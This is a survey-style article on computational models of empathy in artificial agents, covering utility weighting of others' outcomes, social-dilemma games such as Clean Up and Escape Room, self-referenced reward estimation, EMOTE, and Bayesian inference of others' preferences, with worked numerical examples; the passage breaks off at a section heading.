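# Computational models of empathy in artificial agents

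## What empathy means for an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a player in a simulated game, a warehouse robot, a virtual character, or software built on a language model. A computational model of empathy lets such an agent estimate how things are going for another agent and gives that estimate some weight in its choices. This definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Researchers build these models largely because agents that each pursue their own interest often do badly as a group, and partly because researchers want machines to take account of the people around them.

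### Three components of empathy

Psychologists use "empathy" for several capacities. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) lists three. Cognitive empathy is estimating another's situation, feelings or values. Affective empathy is entering a state that matches the other's emotion. Empathic concern, which some authors call motivational empathy, is giving weight to the other's outcome in one's own choices.

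Suppose a delivery robot passes another robot whose wheel has jammed in a floor grating. The delivery robot shows cognitive empathy if it sees the wheel spinning while the chassis stays still and infers that the other robot is draining its battery and cannot free itself. It shows affective empathy if the sight raises an internal distress signal, the same one that rises when the delivery robot itself gets jammed. Whether it stops to help is a separate question, which depends on whether it gives any weight to the stuck robot's loss when it compares stopping with driving on.

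A robot that perfectly estimates the state of a colleague stuck in a grating, but has no concern for it, drives on. A robot that enters the matching distress but gives its colleague's outcome no weight can relieve that distress more easily by turning its camera away than by helping. A robot that has concern but a poor estimate may push its colleague deeper into the grating. The components of empathy are also partly separate in people. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, which covers drugs, brain stimulation and behavioural treatments, traces affective and cognitive empathy to partly different brain networks and notes that either can be impaired on its own.

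In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) built something close to the warehouse case, focused entirely on the affective part. Their agent computes an "artificial pain" from the difference between what it expects to see and sense of its own body and what it actually perceives. When in pain, it produces an outward display and perceives that display at the same time. This overlap strengthens the connections between the two events, so that seeing the same display in a companion later activates the agent's own pain state. Other units fire when the agent acts but not when it only observes, which distinguishes the companion's pain from its own. The agent then goes to rescue the companion. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related arrangement in a small trained network. The unit that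 drives helping takes input both from units that respond alike to the network's own distress and its partner's, and from units that distinguish the two. The evidence for calling this a "functional analogue" of affective empathy is fairly indirect, because it relies on the sizes of connection weights.

Most models in this field leave out the affective part of empathy. Albarracin and colleagues say explicitly that theirs captures concern without any sharing of emotion. *Implementation of an Artificially Empathetic Robot Swarm* gives the practical reason that robots do not yet commonly have or show emotions, so a swarm has little emotion to match.

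### The general form

The idea can be stated exactly using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. The *reward* is the number an agent receives for what happens to it, such as +1 for eating an apple. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action based on what the agent observes. A *value function* gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a given situation if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. *Utility* is whatever the agent maximises, which for a purely self-interested agent is the same as its reward.

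An empathic agent's utility has an extra part. In most models it looks like this, or can be rearranged to look like this:

U_i = r_i + Σ w_ij · x_ij (summing over every other agent j)

Here r_i is agent i's own reward, x_ij is agent i's estimate of how things are going for agent j, and w_ij is the weight i puts on j's outcome. Suppose stopping reduces the delivery robot's reward by 2, and the robot estimates the benefit to the stuck robot at 10. Stopping then has utility −2 + 10w and driving on has utility 0, so the robot stops if w is above 0.2. If it underestimates the benefit at 4, it stops only if w is above 0.5. An onlooker who sees the robot drive past cannot tell whether its weight or its estimate was too low.

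Published models use different versions of the formula. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds a "social term" to the agent's own reward. In its simplest version, this term is the average outcome of the others times a constant. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a method called reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. In a two-player game with s = 4/5, the other player's reward counts a quarter as much as the agent's own, so w is 1/4. Albarracin and colleagues give the other's reward a weight of λ and the agent's own a weight of 1 − λ. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the form above, with w = λ/(1 − λ), as long as λ is below 1. Because their agents choose with some randomness, this rescaling affects how consistently they pick the better option, but nothing else.

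The formula leaves three things open, and models of empathy differ mainly in how they settle them.

In many simulations, an agent does not need to estimate x_ij, because the program gives it the others' rewards. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used this approach. Mohamed and colleagues object that a reward is a private signal, which one agent could never observe by interacting with another, so success in these simulations does not show whether agents could learn to cooperate without it. Outside a simulation, an agent has to base its estimate on something else, such as its own experience of similar situations or the other's behaviour.

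An agent that gives zero weight to the other's points is self-interested, however good its estimate. With a weight of one, it values a point for the other as much as a point for itself. With a negative weight, it is spiteful and counts the other's gains as losses.

The weight can be the same constant for everyone, or it can vary with who the other agent is, how it has behaved, or who is currently better off. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues are an example of the last case. Written in the general form, their utility puts a positive weight on agents who are worse off than they are and a negative weight on agents who are better off.

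### The games

Researchers mostly test these agents in *social dilemmas*, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. The attraction is that ordinary self-interest fails there, so an effect of concern has room to show. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect, and Albarracin and colleagues use these payoffs (the agent's own comes first):

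| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) calls the desire to get 5 "greed" and the desire to avoid 0 "fear". Two self-interested players therefore end up with 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating.

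If the agent puts a weight w on its partner's payoff, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation wins once w passes 2/3 (λ = 0.4 as a share). Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the threshold is only 1/4 (λ = 0.2). A moderate amount of concern, added mechanically, can therefore reward the wrong partner. Between the two thresholds, at least in a single round, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, because cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4, while cooperating with a cooperator loses it 2 points and gives the partner 3.

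Real cooperation seldom consists of a single action. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extended social dilemmas to games that unfold over many steps, where cooperating and defecting are whole policies that an agent has to learn. To check that a game is a dilemma, researchers run cooperative and defecting policies against each other and see whether the long-run payoffs have the required order. Hughes and colleagues adapted this check to larger groups. They forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to do the cooperative work, then plotted what a cooperator and a defector each earned as the number of other cooperators rose.

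Three such games recur in the research on empathic agents. The rules below are those of Mohamed and colleagues.

**Escape Room.** At each step, every agent stays put, pulls a lever or goes to a door. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls the lever. If at least half the agents (rounded up) pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent standing there earns 10 points. An episode lasts at most five steps. With five agents, the best possible total is 17, from three agents at the lever and two at the door. Pulling the lever benefits only other agents, so self-interested learners don't pull it and earn nothing. If everyone pulls, nobody leaves, so the group also has to divide the roles. Concern for others can make an agent willing to lose a point, but it does little to help the group coordinate. When two others are already at the lever and two are at the door, a weight of just over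 0.05 on each other agent's reward is enough to make pulling worthwhile. When too few others pull, no weight is enough. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced the game in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* with a slightly harsher rule, under which agents lost 1 point for any change of position if too few pulled the lever, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

In **Clean Up**, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Waste builds up in a river and slows apple growth, stopping it entirely above a certain level. Cleaning the river restores growth but earns no reward, and the other agents can eat while one cleans. This is a public-goods problem because the cleaner gives up time it could spend eating, while everyone benefits from the regrowth. The main experiments use five agents and episodes of 1,000 steps.

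In **Commons Harvest**, apples are again worth 1 each, but an apple regrows only if other apples remain nearby, and it regrows faster the more there are. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everyone, so the group needs restraint. Each of the seven agents has a beam that takes 1 from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. The game originated in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), which modelled resources such as fisheries and grazing land.

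### What does not count as empathy in this sense

Much of what is called "artificial empathy" is the recognition and expression of emotion. Researchers in affective computing train software to read faces, voices and gestures and respond fittingly. Feng and colleagues describe a robot that plays chess with children, reads the state of the game and the child's face, and offers encouragement. They object that emotion in such systems is only a label, with no internal state behind it. To have empathic concern, a robot would instead need an objective that depends on how the child fares. Without one, it may still name the child's sadness correctly and say something kind. *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (2023) places emotion recognition and expression among the low-level mechanisms of empathy. This seems about right, because recognition can estimate how the child feels but cannot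 make the child's welfare count in the robot's objective.

Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and use them to predict its actions, is not enough for empathy either, though usage varies. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) calls an agent "empathetic" if it models the mental states of others, but acknowledges that the agent could use what it learns to cooperate or compete, depending on its objectives. A skilled swindler would be empathetic in this sense, but under the definition used by Albarracin and colleagues, the swindler has cognitive empathy without concern.

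Agents can also cooperate simply because it increases their own reward. Yang and colleagues' agents learn to give rewards to one another. In the two-player Escape Room, one agent learns to reward the other for pulling the lever, then walks out of the door, and the pair comes close to the best possible total of 9. In Clean Up, one agent cleans while the other eats nearly all the apples and rewards it for cleaning. The groups do very well, yet each agent that gives rewards is maximising its own reward, and each agent that does the work is rewarded for it. When the researchers paired one of these agents with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner took the incentives and cooperated, while the agent giving them defected.

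An empathic agent maximises its own utility, but that does not make it selfish, because utility is different from reward. The extra term in its utility is the other's outcome, which still counts when nobody pays the agent. The paid worker's extra term is a transfer it receives, so its reason to work ends when the transfer stops.

### Where the models came from

The estimate and the weight have separate histories. The weight comes mostly from economics and social psychology, where researchers proposed *social preferences* to explain why people in experiments share money and punish cheats at a cost to themselves. The economists Fehr and Schmidt defined a utility function that falls when a person has less than others, and also when the person has more. Hughes and colleagues adapted it for learning agents. In a game that unfolds over time, rewards arrive at different moments, so comparing them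 at any one step reveals little about who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards count for less.

Affective computing offers ways to estimate a person's state from outward signals, and designers of virtual characters have added models of how emotions arise. Many of the learning agents draw instead on *simulation theory*, the philosophical view that people understand others by re-creating another person's mental states in their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* traces the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith on sympathy and to Theodor Lipps on *Einfühlung*, and dates the modern theory to two 1986 articles, one by Robert Gordon and one by Jane Heal. Both argued against the rival "theory-theory", the view that people understand each other by applying something like a theory of how minds work.

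Simulation appeals to engineers because an agent can assess another's situation with the same machinery it uses to assess its own. Albarracin and colleagues give their agent a model of its partner with the same structure as its model of itself, and Mohamed and colleagues have each agent calculate the reward it would have received in the other's place. The accuracy of this approach depends on how similar the two agents are.

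## Judging another's outcome by one's own experience

A robot that has jammed its wheel in a grating can use that experience to judge how bad the situation is for another robot stuck there. *Self-reference* means estimating another's outcome with a reward model or value function learned from one's own experience.

Researchers used this idea to infer other agents' goals before they used it to model concern. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that infer another player's goal by working out what their own goal would have been had they acted the same way. Each agent's policy network takes in the situation, the agent's goal and a guess at the other player's goal. The agent corrects this guess ten times per move by running the same network from the other player's position and comparing the predicted move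 with the real one. In one game, two players collected coins of three colours on a grid. Each had a secret colour, and both earned most by collecting only the two secret colours. Agents that inferred their partner's colour clearly outscored agents that ignored the partner and agents that only learned to predict its moves. However, they inferred goals to increase their own reward and gave no weight to the other player's outcome. The same method also helped them in an adversarial game.

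### Swapping places

Concerned about side effects, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) added a weight in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* that balances the agent's own reward against its estimate of another's outcome. A designer who rewards a robot for cleaning a room is unlikely to think of every way the robot could hurt the cat, but a robot that has learned to avoid collisions to protect itself has also learned something about how a collision would affect the cat.

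Their method extends deep Q-learning, in which an agent trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. The empathic agent trains two such networks. The ordinary network Q covers only the agent's own reward, while Q_emp chooses the actions. After each action, the agent notes its reward r and the new situation s′. It then constructs an imaginary situation s″, in which it and the other agent have swapped positions, and uses the ordinary network to work out how good s″ would be for itself. Finally it moves its estimate Q_emp for that action towards this target:

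β · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s″, a′)

Here γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward, and the maximum is over the next action a′. When the selfishness parameter β is 1, the agent is an ordinary self-interested learner, and when β is 0, it counts only the other's estimated outcome. In the general form from the previous section, w = (1 − β)/β, so β = 0.5 weights the two outcomes equally.

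Suppose, with invented numbers, that running into the cat is worth 50 to the robot and going round it is worth 45. Being in the cat's place is worth 0 after a collision and 40 after a detour, with the discount already applied. A robot with β = 1 runs into the cat. With β = 0.75, the collision scores 37.5 and the detour scores 33.75 + 10 = 43.75, so the robot goes round. The robot chooses the detour when β is below about 0.89.

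Bussmann and colleagues tested almost exactly this case. A robot on a grid earned 1 point for every step it stayed in working order, up to 500 steps, while a cat wandered at random. In a collision, whichever of the two was above or to the right harmed the other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average. The selfish robots had an advantage because the cat was the only source of danger, and it left the grid once harmed. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

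In a second test, a robot and a human shared nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1.0 to it, its second 0.9, and so on, so a robot with three would gain 0.7 from a fourth, while a human with none would gain 1.0 from a first. Selfish robots hoarded the batteries. The split was most equal at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human.

These experiments were proofs of concept, with five runs of each method. The estimate depended on a swap that the researchers hand-coded and that the program carried out even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view. Taking the maximum over actions also assumes that the other agent will act as well as the learner would in its position, although both the cat and the human in these tests moved at random. Both halves of the target use the ordinary, self-interested network to value what comes next, so an action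 that helps the other agent only if the learner follows it with a second favour against its own interest gets no credit for that favour.

### Translating the other's situation

Imagining oneself in another agent's place gives the wrong answer when the two want different things. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who loves chocolate, dislikes liquorice, and sees another person enjoying liquorice. The observer will misjudge the other person's pleasure if they imagine eating the liquorice themselves, but will get it about right if they imagine that the liquorice is chocolate.

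EMOTE learns this kind of substitution from behaviour. A neural network called the Imagination Network takes the situation as the other agent sees it and produces an altered version, the "empathetic state". The learner then feeds the altered situation into a copy of its own Q. Training adjusts the Imagination Network to reduce this quantity:

(1 − δ) · (mismatch with the other's action) + δ · (size of the alteration)

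The mismatch is large when the learner's Q, applied to the altered situation, rates a different action highest from the one the other agent took. The second part discourages needless changes, so that walls remain walls. Senadeera and colleagues' 2023 preprint illustrates the process with one agent that seeks green pellets and another that seeks red ones. The second agent has a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, and it moves left. In its place, the first agent would have moved down. If the Imagination Network swaps the colours, the first agent's Q also rates moving left highest. The value it gives that move becomes the estimate of the move's value to the second agent.

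At δ = 1, the network learns only to reproduce the scene, and the learner again assumes that the other agent shares its tastes. High values of δ still worked well in practice, since most of a scene means the same to both agents.

The learner can then recover a reward by subtracting the value of what comes next:

R̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ · max Q̂(s′, a′)

Suppose a step gives a reward of −1, reaching a pellet gives 10 and ends the game, and γ is 0.9. The value of moving towards the pellet is 10 from one move away and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 from two moves away. Subtracting 0.9 × 10 from 8 gives −1, which is the reward for the step.

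Many different rewards can usually explain the same behaviour. An agent walking from A to B, for example, might like B or dislike A. EMOTE narrows these to one by tying the other agent's values to the learner's. It assumes that the agents are "analogous", meaning that for everything one values, the other values something to a similar degree. This is a strong assumption about intensity, because doubling all of an agent's rewards would not change its best actions. An observer therefore could not tell from its choices that it likes liquorice twice as much as the learner likes chocolate.

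Senadeera and colleagues trained learners on a mixture of their own reward and the inferred rewards of others. In a game where three agents each collected pellets of their own colour, a selfish learner trampled an average of 2.38 of the second agent's pellets and 1.66 of the third's. A learner using one version of EMOTE trampled 1.75 and 1.08, the same as one using a hand-written rule that swapped the colours correctly. It collected all its own pellets in 93% of games, compared with 95% for the selfish learner. The best older method for inferring rewards gave fairly similar averages of 1.90 and 1.26, and the error margins overlap.

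The differences were larger in games where the learner could help or harm another agent directly. In one, the other agent was locked in, and the learner could open the door by stepping on a button, but lost a point for doing so. A selfish learner opened the door in 44% of games, and the two versions of EMOTE in 99% and 83%. An earlier method by the same group also reached 99%. When only one of the other agent's pellets was behind the door, however, the earlier method opened it in 17% of games, against 40% and 38% for EMOTE. The earlier method had wrongly inferred that the other agent disliked having the door open. In another game, the learner gained 10 points for harming the other agent. Selfish learners did so in 50% of games, and EMOTE learners in 24% and 17%. Concern for the other agent could also make the learner win less often. In a variant where the other agent cared only about harming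 the learner, EMOTE learners won 44% and 47% of games, against 73% for the selfish ones.

A person can check what the learner has assumed by looking at the altered scenes. In most of them, the network had correctly changed the other agent's pellets to the learner's colour and replaced the learner's own pellets with floor. But in the game with a pellet behind the door, it sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's pellets. The button stood in front of the door, so an agent heading for the door looked much like one heading for the button. The altered scene therefore reflects the goal that the other agent's movements suggest, which may differ from its actual goal.

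EMOTE also needs a record of what the other agent saw and did, and that agent must follow a fixed policy. Each additional agent requires its own Imagination Network. Some pairs of agents have nothing to translate between them, and Senadeera and colleagues give the example of a learner that collects objects and another agent that explores. If the other agent's goals are richer than the learner's, the learner will reduce them to its own simpler terms.

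### Learning one's own reward and applying it to others

Mohamed and colleagues return to the simpler assumption that the agents are alike, and apply it to groups in which all agents learn at once. During training, each agent receives what every agent observed and did at each step, but only its own reward. This is still a lot of information, so the setup suits robots that share sensor data better than it suits strangers who only watch each other from outside.

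The agent begins by fitting a model f_i of its own reward. The model takes in what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed next, and training minimises the squared error

½ · (f_i(o_i, a_i, o_i′) − r_i)²

averaged over the agent's own steps. Each observation is centred on the agent that makes it, so the same model can take in another agent's step:

r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j′)

The result estimates what agent i would have earned in agent j's place. If both agents get rewards for the same events in the same way, it also estimates what j actually earned. An agent that settles into cleaning the river stops eating apples, so its model could become less accurate at predicting the reward for an apple. To prevent this, each agent keeps up to 2,048 of its past rewarded steps and continues to train its model on them. It also ignores the estimates for its first 20,000 steps, while the model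 is still inaccurate.

The agent then keeps a running trace for everyone, like the running totals of Hughes and colleagues but built from its own estimates:

e_ij ← k · e_ij + r̂_ij

with k below 1, so that older rewards fade. The trace looks only backwards. An agent that has just cleaned the river appears to be doing badly, even if apples are about to grow for it. Some versions therefore add a look-ahead, in which agent i applies its own value function V_i to j's next observation:

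x_ij = e_ij + c · γ · V_i(o_j′), where c = (1 − γ)/(1 − k)

The factor c puts the two parts on the same scale. If an agent earns 1 point at every step and k is 0.9, its trace settles at 10. With the γ of 0.99 used in these experiments, its value is 100, and multiplying by c = 0.1 reduces that to 10.

### In the reward or in the policy update

The estimate x_ij can then influence learning in two places. In *Self-Referenced Reward*, the agent adds a social term to its reward and learns from the sum. The social term changes both the agent's policy and its value function, so a poor estimate damages both.

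*Self-Referenced Advantage* leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent assigns credit to its actions. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes an action more likely if things went better afterwards than the value function predicted, and less likely if they went worse. The agent here computes a similar score for every other agent's step, using its own reward model and value function:

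score_ij = r̂_ij + γ · V_i(o_j′) − V_i(o_j)

The agent adds later scores with decreasing weight, then averages over the other agents and mixes the result into the credit for its own action. Suppose agent i eats the last apple in a patch where j was feeding, and i's own estimate of the value of j's position falls from 20 to 12. If j earns nothing at that step, the score is 0 + 0.99 × 12 − 20, or about −8.1. Agent i becomes less inclined to strip patches, although its own reward for eating the apple hasn't changed.

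Whether concern for others works better in the reward or in the policy update depends on the kind of concern. Mohamed and colleagues tried simple benevolence, which adds the others' average outcome; inequity aversion, which penalises gaps; and social value orientation, which fixes a ratio between one's own outcome and the others'. Benevolence was generally safer in the policy update. Inequity aversion did better in the reward, where being ahead lowers the agent's reward and the agent can learn to avoid it. In the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others', and nothing pushes the agent to close the gap. Concern in the policy update also has less effect in larger groups, because averaging over the others dilutes the effect on any one of them. In Escape Room, benevolence in the policy update reached 93% of the best possible total with five agents,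 69% with ten and 0% with twelve.

### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

Each agent learned independently, with its own policy, value function and reward model. Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings on three training runs with different random seeds, then trained each chosen learner from scratch on eight new seeds. The table gives averages over those eight runs. Escape Room and Clean Up had five agents, and Commons Harvest had seven. "Poorest" is the return of the agent that earned least.

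| Learner | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for others | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, own estimates in policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
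| Inequity aversion, own estimates in reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Escape Room, an agent that has left through the open door has learned the value of being there, so it can recognise the benefit to another agent in the same position. Inequity-averse agents using their own estimates reached the optimum of 17 on every seed. However, the method is sensitive to its settings. At every group size from two to twelve, at least one self-referenced variant reached the optimum, but with five or more agents only two or three of the sixteen variants came within 10% of it. In groups of five, agents with benevolence in their reward but without the look-ahead earned nothing. Agents that never reach the door have no exit reward to learn from, so they assign no value to opening it for others.

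The Clean Up result is the most surprising. Inequity-averse agents produced more with their own estimates than with the true rewards, and the poorest agent received more than twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards are a hindrance because they make an agent that has just eaten look far ahead of one that is cleaning. Agents with a strong dislike of being ahead then stop eating altogether, so the tuning selected a weak dislike. But the learner with true rewards had no look-ahead, and adding look-ahead roughly doubled the self-referenced learner's output. Half of that learner's 1,353 apples is well below the 964 produced with true rewards. The advantage therefore probably comes from valuing the cleaner's future, and there is little reason to think that estimates are better than true rewards. With only three agents, true rewards produced more, at 820 apples compared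 with 664 for estimates, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

The shortfall from using estimated rewards is clearest in Commons Harvest. Benevolent agents using their own estimates doubled the output of agents without concern, and ate apples about four times later on average, a sign of restraint. But benevolent agents with the true rewards produced 657, and agents with social value orientation and true rewards produced 744. Estimating rewards was harder here because the reward model used image features that the policy had learned for other purposes, and the large beam penalty dominated its training. Inequity aversion with true rewards produced −1,935, which is possible only if agents were shooting each other. An agent that dislikes being behind has a motive to fire at whoever is ahead.

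### Who bears the cost

A high total can hide a very bad outcome for an individual agent. The benevolent agents that produced 1,530 apples in Clean Up split into eaters and cleaners. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing for the whole run. The inequity-averse agents with their own estimates produced about 12% fewer apples, but each ate close to a fifth of them. Their two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an even split.

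Self-reference alone does not explain this fairness. When Mohamed and colleagues put the same kind of estimates into the reward of benevolent agents, those agents split into eaters and cleaners, just as the ones with true rewards had. A benevolent agent's reward adds up outcomes regardless of who gets the apples, so it does not penalize one agent doing all the cleaning, whereas an inequity-averse agent's reward does.

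A similar problem arose in Commons Harvest, where, with true rewards and benevolence, one of the seven agents took about 560 of the 657 points. Measures of fairness can mislead here too. Mohamed and colleagues used Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls towards zero if anyone gets nothing. In this game, the highest score went to a control that only rescaled the agent's own reward and ignored everyone else.

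In Escape Room, inequality is built into each episode because three of the five agents have to lose points on the lever while two leave. The agents can be treated fairly only if they take turns, but without further help the same two left every time. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a "standing ledger", a running average of its estimates of what everyone earned in past episodes. An agent that has been ahead of the others gets less credit for further gains. With the ledger, inequity-averse agents shared the exits on all eight seeds, and the worst-off agent went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining about 1.3. The group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

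The missing 4 points are a failure of coordination. Once every agent sometimes pulls the lever, success depends on the right number pulling it at the same time. If five agents each pulled independently at the first step with probability 0.35, exactly three would pull 18% of the time, which is the rate the researchers observed. Replacing the private ledgers with one accurate shared ledger hardly changed the result. The agents had a good enough idea of whose turn it was to benefit, but no way to agree on who should pull the lever this time.

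### When agents see only part of the map

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that saw only a 15 × 15 window around themselves, so an agent judging another had to interpret a view it might never have had. Benevolence in the policy update still worked well, producing about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, and 1,725 when the agents had memory. Benevolent agents with true rewards again produced more, but their poorest member again got nothing.

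Inequity aversion with the look-ahead was the fairest learner under the full view, but its output in Clean Up fell to zero apples when the agents had no memory. Two further runs point to the look-ahead as the cause. Removing it brought output back to 111 apples, and adding it to agents that had the true rewards reduced theirs from 573 to zero. The reward estimates were still accurate, with a correlation with the true rewards between 0.98 and 0.99. The value function had learned to estimate the value of positions from the agent's own window, and its estimates were wrong for unfamiliar ones, so an agent that dislikes being ahead reacted to gaps that did not exist. In the policy update, the same kind of error seems only to add noise.

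An agent that judges others by its own experience can fairly easily recognise that someone has just eaten an apple. Judging that person's prospects from an unfamiliar position is much harder, and the agent can get them badly wrong even when it judges the present accurately.

### When tastes differ

All these methods assume, in some form, that the other agent is like oneself. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), agents try to keep their internal states in balance, and each outwardly displays its condition. An agent reads its partner's display by inverting its own mapping from state to display, which works only if the partner's body is similar enough. Bussmann and colleagues expected an agent's own experience to be a good guide to physical harm in others, but a poor guide to many other rewards. For example, two people may disagree about whether a food is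 delicious or disgusting, and a robot benefits from plugging itself into a wall socket while a cat does not.

The effect of this error depends on whether the agents' preferences differ in strength or in direction. Suppose agent i values an apple at 1 and agent j values it at 2. Agent i, judging by its own value, underestimates j's gain by half, so a weight of w on the estimate has the same effect as a weight of w/2 on j's actual gain. Doubling w corrects this error. But if i likes liquorice and j dislikes it, no positive weight corrects the error, and a larger weight does more harm because i will go to more trouble to give j liquorice.

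Mohamed and colleagues tested agents whose tastes differed in intensity. In Clean Up, two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple and the others earned 1. Every learner kept the settings chosen for identical tastes. Self-referenced agents still divided returns more evenly than agents that used others' true rewards. With self-reference, the poorest agent earned 101 instead of 1 under benevolence, 224 instead of 117 under inequity aversion, and 121 instead of 16 under social value orientation.

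This result offers little reassurance, because the test could hardly have revealed the error it was designed to detect. The agents with true rewards had the information that an apple was worth twice as much to some of the others, but they didn't clearly act on it, so lacking it made little difference. Under every learner, the keener agents ate about as many apples as the rest and so ended up with about twice the return. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose a harder test in which inequity-averse agents have the true rewards and a strong penalty on being ahead. They also point out that people tend to assume others share their preferences and adjust too little from their own viewpoint. It remains unknown whether learning agents would have the same bias. The experiments also didn't include an agent that liked what another disliked and depended on that other agent's concern.

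*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by keeping the agent's own task out of the estimate. Its agent learns several value functions from randomly generated rewards and applies them to the other's situation. An action counts as helpful if it raises these values on average, and as harmful if it lowers them. This is appealing because being able to reach many arbitrary goals is probably good for the other, whatever it wants. Such an agent could recognise that freeing a trapped companion helps the companion, but it could not tell which of two foods the companion prefers.

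EMOTE handles the liquorice example better because it uses the other agent's choices as evidence, though it still measures that agent's pleasure on the learner's own scale. Mohamed and colleagues suggest a similar combination for future work, where an agent would start with its own reward model and correct it based on what others do. Bussmann and colleagues propose letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it, so the learner could find out where its empathy had failed.

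## Inferring what another agent values from its behaviour

An agent that doesn't assume others share its tastes can try to infer theirs from their behaviour. Machine-learning researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. Cognitive scientists use a similar method, *inverse planning*, to model how people understand each other. In these models, the observer asks which goals would lead a sensible planner to act as the person did. EMOTE's translated scenes are one way to use behaviour as evidence, and Bussmann and colleagues suggest that an empathic agent could take account of rewards inferred this way.

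### From choices to values

A Bayesian observer begins with several candidate reward functions and gives each a prior probability, which is its degree of belief before seeing any evidence. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of each choice if a given candidate were true. A common assumption is that better options are likelier but not certain. For two options A and B with utilities U(A) and U(B), the "softmax" rule puts this as

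P(choose A) = e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ))

The temperature τ sets how random the chooser is. When τ is close to 0, the chooser nearly always takes the better option, and when τ is very large, it picks each option about equally often. After each choice, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a household robot considers two hypotheses about a visitor. Either liquorice is worth 2 to her and chocolate 0, or the reverse. Most people prefer chocolate, so the robot starts by giving the first hypothesis a probability of 20% and the second 80%. It also assumes that τ is 1.

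The visitor first takes liquorice from a table that has both. She would do this with probability 0.88 if she prefers liquorice and 0.12 if she prefers chocolate. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 and 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, so the robot now assigns a probability of about 65% to her preferring liquorice. Later, the chocolate is on the table but the liquorice is in the next room, and the effort of fetching it subtracts 1 from its value to her. She fetches it anyway. If she prefers liquorice, it is worth 1 to her after the effort and chocolate is worth 0, so she would fetch it with probability 0.73. If she prefers chocolate, the values are −1 and 2, and the probability is 0.05. The robot's probability that she prefers liquorice rises to 97%. The second choice is stronger evidence than the first because someone who prefers chocolate would hardly ever walk to another room for liquorice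 when chocolate is within reach.

### Why behaviour leaves values open

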